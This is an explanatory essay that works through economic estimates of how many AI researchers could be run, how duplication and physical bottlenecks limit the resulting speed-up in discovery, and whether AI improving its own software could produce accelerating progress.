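Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run if AI became as good as an expert. They put OpenAI's capacity at around 10¹³ tokens a day. For one researcher's working day they use 5 × 10⁵ tokens, the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. The division is simple:

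10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million AI researchers, about twice the number of human researchers in the world. Chan and colleagues allow for the estimate of tokens per researcher-day to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. At the bottom of that range, a single company would have a fifth as many AI researchers as the world now has human ones.

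The estimate assumes that all the hardware OpenAI uses to run models goes to research. Much of it now serves customers, and a company that cut them off would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario for how AI might develop, the leading company gives only 6 percent of its compute to automated research. If OpenAI gave research 6 percent of the capacity in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the 20 million would fall to 1.2 million. AI 2027 still forecasts about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, because it assumes large gains in efficiency before then. When each step of a project depends on the one before, one researcher working at that speed would make faster progress than fifty slower ones, who would have to wait for each other.

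Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. The finding that progress has relied on more expensive models counts against this assumption. If the first expert-level system needed ten times as much computing per token, the same hardware would support 2 million AI researchers.

The number of tokens in a researcher-day is also uncertain because a model working for eight hours does not necessarily achieve what a person would in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the best systems of early 2025 matched experts on RE-Bench only up to a time limit of about four hours. With longer limits, 5 × 10⁵ tokens produced less than a researcher's day of work.

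Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), which uses two ways of converting a token count into a number of digital workers. Both start from an estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day.

One way to convert tokens into workers is to count a person's thoughts as if they were tokens. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal about 80 million workers. The other way is to count the tokens GPT-5 needs to do a person's work. It typically uses between 100,000 and a million on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full working day, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to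 around 300 million.

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, which gives a much lower figure for OpenAI of about 100,000 workers. The estimates differ partly because the methods measure different things. Much of what a brain does is unrelated to the task, and nobody knows how much computing it performs. Tokens per task seem the better guide because they measure what a model uses to do the task. But counting tokens works only for tasks the model can already do, and Epoch AI warns that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people.

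The supply of tokens is uncertain too, because a chip generates fewer of them when the model has more text to process. In its article on the compute crunch, Epoch AI calculated the output of the world's stock of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, if they all ran a capable open-weight model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as when an agent works with a large body of code, they could have produced 500 million, one fortieth as many. Research agents read papers, code and the results of earlier experiments, so their rate is probably closer to the lower figure.

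Even a large error in the estimated number of AI researchers changes the date of parity only modestly. If their number grows 25-fold a year, a tenfold overestimate of the starting number means parity would arrive less than nine months later than forecast. At fivefold growth, the delay is about 17 months. A much longer delay would require a mistake about ability, such as AI systems never learning to judge which results matter.

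The stock estimate also suggests that AI researchers could arrive more abruptly than in the table above, where AI starts at 1 percent. The hardware for millions of them would already be running when AI became good enough, so a developer could create most of that workforce by reassigning machines. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. Even the low estimate of 2 million AI researchers is 200 times that. AI researchers could also arrive more gradually, if AI masters research one task at a time and people keep doing the rest.

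Hardware already on order will raise these numbers further. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Each agent can also work 24 hours a day, three times as long as a person working an eight-hour day. But how many human researchers the agents would be worth depends on how good they are at research.

### Quality and duplication

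The number of human researchers an AI system can match varies enormously by task. A count of AI researchers treats all units of thinking as equal, and averaging over many tasks hides the differences. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did in one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, AlphaFold matched 150 million researchers on that task, but it could not replace even one in designing a drug trial.

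Numbers may also be a poor substitute for talent. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, won a game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that a gain in ability can be worth a vast number of extra people, and note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. Chan and colleagues suggest that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

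Whether a count of AI researchers overstates or understates their contribution depends on how good AI becomes. If it stays mediocre, 20 million AI researchers may contribute far less than the same number of human ones. More copies of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, with the same poor judgement, might well have made the same mistakes. But if AI surpasses the best people, the count will understate its contribution, because each copy could do work that no number of ordinary researchers could.

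Chess is also unusually ill-suited to a crowd, since everyone has to agree on a single move. In research, people can pursue different ideas at the same time and keep whatever works. Having more researchers then makes up for having less talented ones wherever good results are easy to recognise. For example, a thousand mediocre attempts at a proof are useful if a computer can check each one. Mediocre proposals for a research programme are much less useful in such numbers, because someone has to read them and decide which are any good.

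Duplication reduces the value of extra researchers even when they are all excellent, since two people who have the same idea make one discovery. Economists often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an exponent of 0.75, following Bloom and colleagues. With that exponent, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 30 times as fast (100^0.75). Growth of 25-fold in AI researchers speeds up research 11-fold, and fivefold growth speeds it up 3.3-fold.

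Copies of one AI system might duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. The copies have the same training and may try the same ideas, whereas people differ in education and experience. A developer can counter this by assigning the copies different problems or running several different models. The copies can also share what they learn much faster than people can.

Adding AI researchers may also waste less effort than adding human ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of what looks like duplication among people is really a decline in average ability. The most able people tend to go into research first, so each expansion of the workforce brings in somewhat weaker researchers, whereas copies of an AI system are all equally able. On this argument, the exponent for AI would be closer to 1, and the 25-fold and fivefold growth rates would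 need only a small reduction.

Even with a harsher discount, AI research effort grows much faster than human effort. With an exponent of 0.5, 25-fold growth gives a fivefold speed-up each year, and fivefold growth gives about a 2.2-fold speed-up. But economists estimated these exponents from workforces that grew by a few percent a year, and they may not hold when millions of researchers arrive at once. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that progress could then depend on how well anyone can divide research into separate pieces, coordinate the work and combine the results.

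## From more researchers to faster discovery

The argument's third premise is that more research effort brings much faster technical progress. Economists have a standard equation for this relationship, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to argue that AI would fit a century of progress into a decade. Their critics doubt that a shortage of thinking is the main limit on research. If experiments, equipment and waiting time matter more, millions of AI researchers might speed up discovery only a little.

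### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to research effort and to the progress already made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this version:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. *S* is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. Lambda (λ) and beta (β) stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

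Lambda is the exponent that accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a value of 0.75, which means that doubling research effort makes progress 1.68 times as fast.

Beta determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. They get harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse set beta at 2.4. With a lambda of 0.75, this means researchers need about nine times as much effort to keep up the same pace after technology has doubled (2^(2.4/0.75) ≈ 9.2).

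Both values come from Bloom and colleagues, who studied why growing numbers of researchers had not brought faster growth. Between 1930 and 2020, research effort rose about twentyfold while the rate of technical progress stayed roughly constant. If ideas had remained as easy to find, progress should have become about nine times as fast, even after allowing for duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in computer chips, where the regular doubling of chip density known as Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

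The two effects are hard to separate in the data, because either duplicated work or harder problems could lower output per researcher. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, beta would have to be 3.1 to fit the same history. Chan and colleagues apply an equation of the same form to AI research, where experiments also need compute.

Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used four decades of data on American firms and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, while firms' average growth, after accounting for growth in their patents, had declined. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Washington think tank EIG, points out that adding researchers is the obvious remedy for slow growth if Bloom and colleagues are right. If Fort and colleagues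 are right instead, the obstacle may lie elsewhere, and large numbers of AI researchers might produce plenty of inventions that do little for productivity. But patents are a rough measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them for smaller advances.

Another explanation for steady growth is that researchers have spread their effort over a growing range of products, so no single product gets more attention than before. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) objects that this would imply an implausibly large benefit from reducing variety. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting the range of products to what people had in early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. The paper concludes that growing product variety is not the main explanation, which leaves more for diminishing returns to explain.

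### A century in a decade

To calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse first work out how much technology improves in a normal century. In their equation, when research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. After a hundred years, technology is about 3.5 times as productive. To make the same gain in ten years, it has to improve ten times as fast, at about 12.5 percent a year.

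Research effort must first jump enough to make progress ten times as fast. Because of duplication, this takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort. Effort must then keep growing ten times as fast as it used to, at 40 percent a year, because ideas now get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over the decade that is a further rise of 1.4^10, or about 29-fold. The total is

21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

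so a century in a decade takes roughly 600 times as much research effort. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double about once a year, which makes a thousandfold rise.

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after parity, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would become about 50 times as productive, a gain that would have taken more than three hundred years at the old pace. Solving the equation in continuous time gives slightly less than three hundred years, which is still far more than a decade.

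The equation also implies steeply diminishing returns. In the aggressive scenario, research effort rises by a factor of 10^14, and the decade produces roughly 670 years of progress. That is ten million times the effort of the conservative scenario for a little more than twice the progress.

These results assume that lambda stays at 0.75 however many researchers there are. Going from ten million researchers to twenty million would speed up progress by the same proportion as going from ten to twenty. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this assumption with a less favourable equation, which they credit to a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell:

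growth rate of *A* = θ × ln *S*

In this version of the equation, every tenfold rise in research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. The units are chosen so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as in the original equation, and growth starts at 1.5 percent a year. Each tenfold rise then adds about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold rise is seven tenfold rises, which brings growth to 19.6 percent a year.

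That is 13 times the starting rate, but technology would grow this fast only at the end of the decade. If research effort rose fivefold a year, progress would average about seven times the old pace, and the decade would bring roughly 70 years of progress instead of 300. This equation also leaves out beta, which amounts to assuming that ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case is no longer clear on this model. But 70 years of progress in a decade would still be a drastic acceleration, so the logarithmic model undermines their headline figure much more than the premise that progress would speed up.

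### Dividing research among millions

The logarithmic model does not explain why huge numbers of researchers would add so little. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, offers a reason, using the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. The standard equation, however, puts no limit on how fast they could do it.

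Trammell proposes that useful research effort is either the effort available or the effort that current tools and organisation can put to work at the same time, whichever is smaller. He calls these tools and forms of organisation "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that lets a group of AI agents work as a team.

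Research is hard to divide because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones and because researchers have to coordinate. Extra hardware allows more experiments to run at once but doesn't shorten any of them, so later steps still have to wait for earlier results. A million AI researchers would each need useful work to do, and they would need a way to learn from each other's results and combine them.

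How much this matters depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the standard equation holds. If it lags behind that supply but still improves faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate continually.

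Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI researchers take over from people, because new copies start with everything the original knows. But he considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technology explosion. In the past, he says, a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work. But he knows of hardly any research on how this would change with millions of AI researchers. One way to find out would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and see when extra agents start mostly repeating what others have done.

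### When thinking is not what research lacks

The strongest objection to the century-in-a-decade calculation is that it counts only thinking as research effort. Research also takes laboratories, materials, people to handle them and time for experiments to run. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of these other inputs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend their equation to allow for this. They write research effort as

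*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The weight of 0.7 on thinking comes from US data in which wages and salaries make up about 70 percent of research spending. If the physical inputs stay fixed, making progress ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times, which is 3.7 times more than before. A century in a decade then takes about 10,000 times as much thinking (620^(1/0.7)). Their conservative scenario supplies a thousand times more than that.

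But a Cobb-Douglas equation assumes that thinking can always compensate for missing equipment, provided there is enough of it. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and a lower number means that replacement is harder. As an illustration, suppose that it is 0.5 and the weights stay the same. The equation becomes

*S* = 1 / (0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*)

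with both inputs starting at 1. However much *C* grows, the term 0.3/*P* remains, so effective research effort can never rise above 1/0.3, or 3.3 times its starting level. With a lambda of 0.75, progress becomes at most 2.5 times as fast. The table gives the immediate effect on the pace of progress, before ideas get harder to find.

| Increase in thinking | If research needs only thinking | Physical inputs fixed, elasticity 1 | Physical inputs fixed, elasticity 0.5 |
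|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 11 times | 2.4 times |
| 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 126 times | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 2.5 times |

Small differences in elasticity change the ceiling a great deal. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Using 0.7 in the same calculation raises the ceiling from 2.5 times to about 8 times.

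Nobody has measured the elasticity between AI thinking and laboratory work. The closest evidence is an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and the economist Benjamin Jones, which Jones reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The study estimated how well different people's contributions substitute for each other. The median field had an elasticity of about 0.5, and no field reached 1. Because the study did not compare thinking with equipment, it supports the pessimistic column of the table only indirectly.

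Jones also points to tools that already far outperform people. A computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He also thinks that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes quickly, has not by itself sped up drug design very much. These examples are evidence against expecting a great deal from AI that is brilliant at a few tasks. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all of a researcher's work, since no earlier tool came close to that.

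Jones's own model separates the two possibilities. In it, laboratories can move money towards whatever is holding them back, so its ceilings differ from those in the table. He assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and that a third of research spending now goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, the ceiling would be 4 times the current speed, rising to 9 times at half of those tasks and 225 times at 90 percent.

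Even these ceilings are generous, because they assume that microscopes, particle accelerators and every other research machine also improve without limit. In a version of the model where AI can do only half of what machines now do, infinite intelligence at those tasks speeds up progress by 44 percent. The speed-up in this model depends most on the range of tasks AI can take over, including laboratory work. For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over more than half of all human research tasks.

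### Differences between fields

Mathematics depends on thinking more than almost any other field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that reasoning and routine mathematical labour make up about 90 percent of what holds pure mathematics back, and that AI could plausibly make it ten times faster. If the 90 percent figure is right, tenfold is also the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Some of the reasoning may also be impossible to do in parallel. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that certain mathematical problems require a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last, so faster chips would help but adding more chips would not.

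Jones groups software design with mathematics because cognition makes up nearly all of the work. A programmer can often test a change within minutes at almost no cost. This is less true of AI models, because testing a new training method may take a lot of compute. Programs that people use also need some testing with users, and adding programmers does not make users respond any faster.

Materials research is partly computational and partly physical. AI systems such as GNoME can search huge numbers of possible compounds for promising ones. A chemist still has to make a sample and check that it behaves as predicted, and finding out how a material ages can take years. Better predictions would leave fewer samples to make, so the speed-up depends on how many failures the computer can rule out in advance.

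Drug development faces a harder limit because drugs have to be tested in people. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to wait five years. AI could propose better drugs so that fewer trials fail, and companies could run more trials at once, but neither would shorten a given trial.

Regulators also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the results of its final trials came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government can change such a rule much more easily than it can speed up biological processes in the human body.

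Much of the rest of medical research is manual. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and only one of those six was among the five most important. If AI helps only with the reading and the ideas, the gain is small. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives the example of a project in which reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent.

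In particle physics, researchers could make theoretical progress by thinking harder and reanalysing old data. But when two theories predict the same results for everything existing machines can measure, deciding between them requires a new machine, which may take many years to build. Computers have already transformed important parts of the field, but Jones reports that people still do a large share of its important tasks.

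### Getting more from experiments

The ceilings above assume that physical inputs stay fixed, and the main replies to the objection challenge this assumption. In the illustration with an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to physical inputs. With unlimited thinking, progress could be ten times as fast if the world had about 6.5 times as much experimental capacity (21.5 × 0.3). This increase could come equally from more laboratories or from experiments that are each 6.5 times as informative. Keeping up that pace for a decade would require about 190 times as much experimental capacity (620 × 0.3), because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

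One way to increase it is to choose experiments better. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were scarce and thinking abundant, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments and analysing their results. Some evidence for this comes from AI research, where an experiment is usually a computer run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. It estimates that with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, better choices double the research value of a given amount of compute.

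If the same held in laboratories, better choices might provide the 6.5-fold gain, which is fewer than three doublings, but a 190-fold gain would take seven or eight. Good design is also limited by what an experiment can reveal, so no choice of patients or doses will show within a month an effect that takes five years to appear.

Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help in materials science, biochemistry, robotics and even the social sciences. Aircraft designers already use simulations to build fewer prototypes. But a simulation is reliable only where scientists understand the process well enough, and they usually check that by comparing the simulation with real measurements. Liu and colleagues also say that computers have to solve some physical simulations step by step, so running them on more hardware would not necessarily produce an answer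 sooner.

The third possibility is to do more experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into laboratory work first, perhaps directed by AI scientists, and robots to take over later. Robotic laboratories could run day and night and test thousands of samples at once. They would be most useful where each experiment is short and cheap, as in much of chemistry, and least useful where one experiment needs a unique machine or a long wait. They also take time to build, so a large expansion would probably come years after the surge in thinking unless robots could build more robots.

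After weighing these replies, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that at least a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their case is strongest for fields where researchers can run accurate simulations or quick experiments. For medicine and particle physics, the ceilings in Jones's model seem a better guide to the first few years, before new laboratories and machines are ready.

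### Research and the rest of the economy

Even if many fields speed up, the economy as a whole might not. MacAskill and Moorhouse answered the problem of slow fields by arguing that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field does not control it. Jones disagrees about how to take the average, because people want health, housing, transport and energy together, and abundance in one does not make up for scarcity in another. He expects bottlenecks both among the tasks within a field and among the industries that use the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede part of this, since an industry that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy when its prices fall.

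Jones had made a similar argument in his review of Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which suggests it could not. But over the past 10,000 years, growth in world output has sped up a great deal. Davidson explained this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can always build more AI systems. Davidson concluded that growth above 30 percent was plausible but far from certain.

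Jones thought it very unlikely. He noted that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the US economy to a couple of percent. Computing power has grown by more than 30 percent a year for decades without making the economy grow faster. He also expected people and companies whose skills or equipment lost their value, such as pilots and airlines, to resist such rapid change.

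Davidson replied that AI could provide expert medical, legal and teaching services to everyone without much new infrastructure. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all economic tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson estimated a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, which he considered standard. As with research, much of the dispute is about how well abundant inputs can replace scarce ones.

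Epoch AI argues that AI will raise growth mainly by automating ordinary work rather than research. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI estimates that private and public research together accounted for about 0.4 points of this, or a fifth. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half, and most of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. The richer economy that resulted from automating ordinary work could pay for faster progress of every kind.

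The estimate of a fifth is questionable because the benefits of a discovery spread to firms and countries that did not pay for it and are hard to trace. Epoch AI acknowledges this but doubts that counting those benefits could make research the main source of growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that growth could become explosive even if research proved much harder than expected, because cheap computation could do the work that people do now. Diminishing returns to research are thus a weaker objection to explosive growth than to a century of discoveries in a decade.

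A technology can also matter much more for power than for the economy. Nuclear weapons added almost nothing to economic output, but they changed relations between states within a few years. An actor that used AI researchers to find a new weapon, or a way into its rivals' computer systems, could gain power even if Epoch AI were right about economic growth.

The order in which AI takes over different jobs may matter more for the argument. Epoch AI expects that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already have replaced many other workers, because research demands a wide range of abilities. Governments and the public would then see several waves of disruption before science sped up, and would have more time to respond. AI research could be an exception, because it needs little laboratory work and the companies that do it are already handing much of it to their own systems.

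## When AI research improves AI itself

A better AI system can help build its successor. If a developer finds a way to run a model with half the computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. If the developer finds a way to train a more capable model, each AI researcher does better work. Either way, the next round of research should go faster, and its results can speed up the round after that. If this loop became strong enough, it would set off an intelligence explosion.

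Other technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because each generation could do more of the work of building the next. Chip design software speeds up some steps while people do the rest, but AI that could do all AI research would speed up the whole process each time it improved.

The loop can run through software or hardware. Software includes the algorithms, training data and code behind a model, and a developer can use improvements to these almost immediately on machines it already owns. Better chips usually take years, because manufacturers have to build factories and data centres. Software could therefore improve many times over while the hardware barely changed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress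 could keep accelerating even if the supply of hardware stopped growing.

### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues start from the idea production function, with *A* now standing for the quality of AI software and *E* for research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

As before, lambda (λ) allows for duplicated work and beta (β) for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* and a constant *c* gives

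growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

The returns to research effort, *r*, are lambda divided by beta. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is below 1, problems get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down. In the long run, *r* is also the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles.

A software improvement is easiest to convert into a number of extra automated researchers when it makes models cheaper to run. If it makes models more capable instead, someone has to decide how many extra researchers the added capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to the added capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

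For technology as a whole, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use imply an *r* of only about 0.3 (0.75 / 2.4), which is so low that the loop would fade.

AI software has improved much more for each increase in effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds a year, which means efficiency triples. They assume that research effort, including compute for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1.

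The two figures measure different things, which makes the difference between them less surprising. Doubling the productivity of an economy requires improving farming, transport, medicine and much else, whereas AI training is one young technology that still has a lot of room for improvement. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold.

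### From today's pace to ten times faster

To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues use a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

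They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is how quickly better software has recently doubled the efficiency of training.

| Doublings | Improvement in software | Months since full automation | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.5 | 2.2 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 15 | 5 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 17 | 11 times |

Software progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. Most of the acceleration comes late, and in the first ten months the pace only somewhat more than doubles. At the original pace, the nine doublings in those 17 months would have taken 40 months.

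If software improved ten times as fast, AI as a whole would speed up by less, because some of its progress comes from additional compute. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that software and additional compute each contributed half of recent AI progress. On that assumption, overall progress would be about 5.5 times as fast if compute kept growing at its old rate, and five times as fast if compute stopped growing.

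The lambda of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. With the economy-wide lambda of 0.75 and the same *r*, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 30 months instead of 17.

On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speedup when millions of automated researchers join the few thousand people who now do the work.

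### Estimates of r

The averages in this example come from Ho and Whitfill's article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of *r* for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

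The estimates could easily be too high, because compute grew rapidly over the period they cover, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that growth. For instance, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but relatively small gains when they use little. Researchers with a fixed stock of hardware might find fewer improvements of this kind. Chan and colleagues' averages imply an *r* of about 1.39, which would fall below 1 if growing compute accounted for 28 percent of it.

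The estimates may also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They may undervalue gains in ability too, because a count of researchers is a poor measure of ability.

Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in each area, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. They measure progress by how efficiently models can be trained, but the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently models run. Nobody knows whether *r* is similar for training and running models.

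Even an accurate estimate of *r* would apply only for a while. Software can't improve forever on given hardware, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, but no one knows how far software could improve before then.

### Compute for experiments

The equation has no term for experiments, which in AI research usually involve training models and comparing the results. If the supply of compute were fixed, millions of automated researchers would have to share the compute that thousands of people now use for experiments.

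*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well thinking can replace compute. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The paper looks at how far the companies shifted towards compute in response. A large shift would suggest that thinking and compute can readily replace each other.

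Whether scarce compute would prevent an explosion depends on which compute is counted as an input. When Whitfill and Wu counted all the compute available for research, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking of 2.58. At that value, more thinking could make up for scarce compute, and the condition for an explosion would again be an *r* above 1.

When Whitfill and Wu counted only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, their estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

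Neither result is strong evidence. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the second result. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests the assumption was wrong for OpenAI in 2024, when about 90 percent of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

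The dispute depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments are informative enough, better software eases the shortage, because a developer that makes training twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments. Thinking and experiments then grow together, and an *r* above 1 is enough for acceleration even if neither can replace the other.

But if only experiments close to full size are informative, greater efficiency doesn't help. Each experiment needs less compute, but the developer can also train a more advanced model with the same compute, and experiments then have to be close to the size of that model. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. However, small experiments would have understated the value of the transformer.

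A shortage of compute could also prevent a runaway explosion while still allowing a large acceleration. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even unlimited superintelligent AI researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That ceiling corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83 if thinking and compute have equal weights. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, progress could at most double in speed. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are too uncertain to tell these cases apart.

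### Work that AI cannot do

Research may also include some tasks that only people can do. As in Jones's model, these tasks would limit the speed of research, but the limit would rise quickly as AI took over more of the work.

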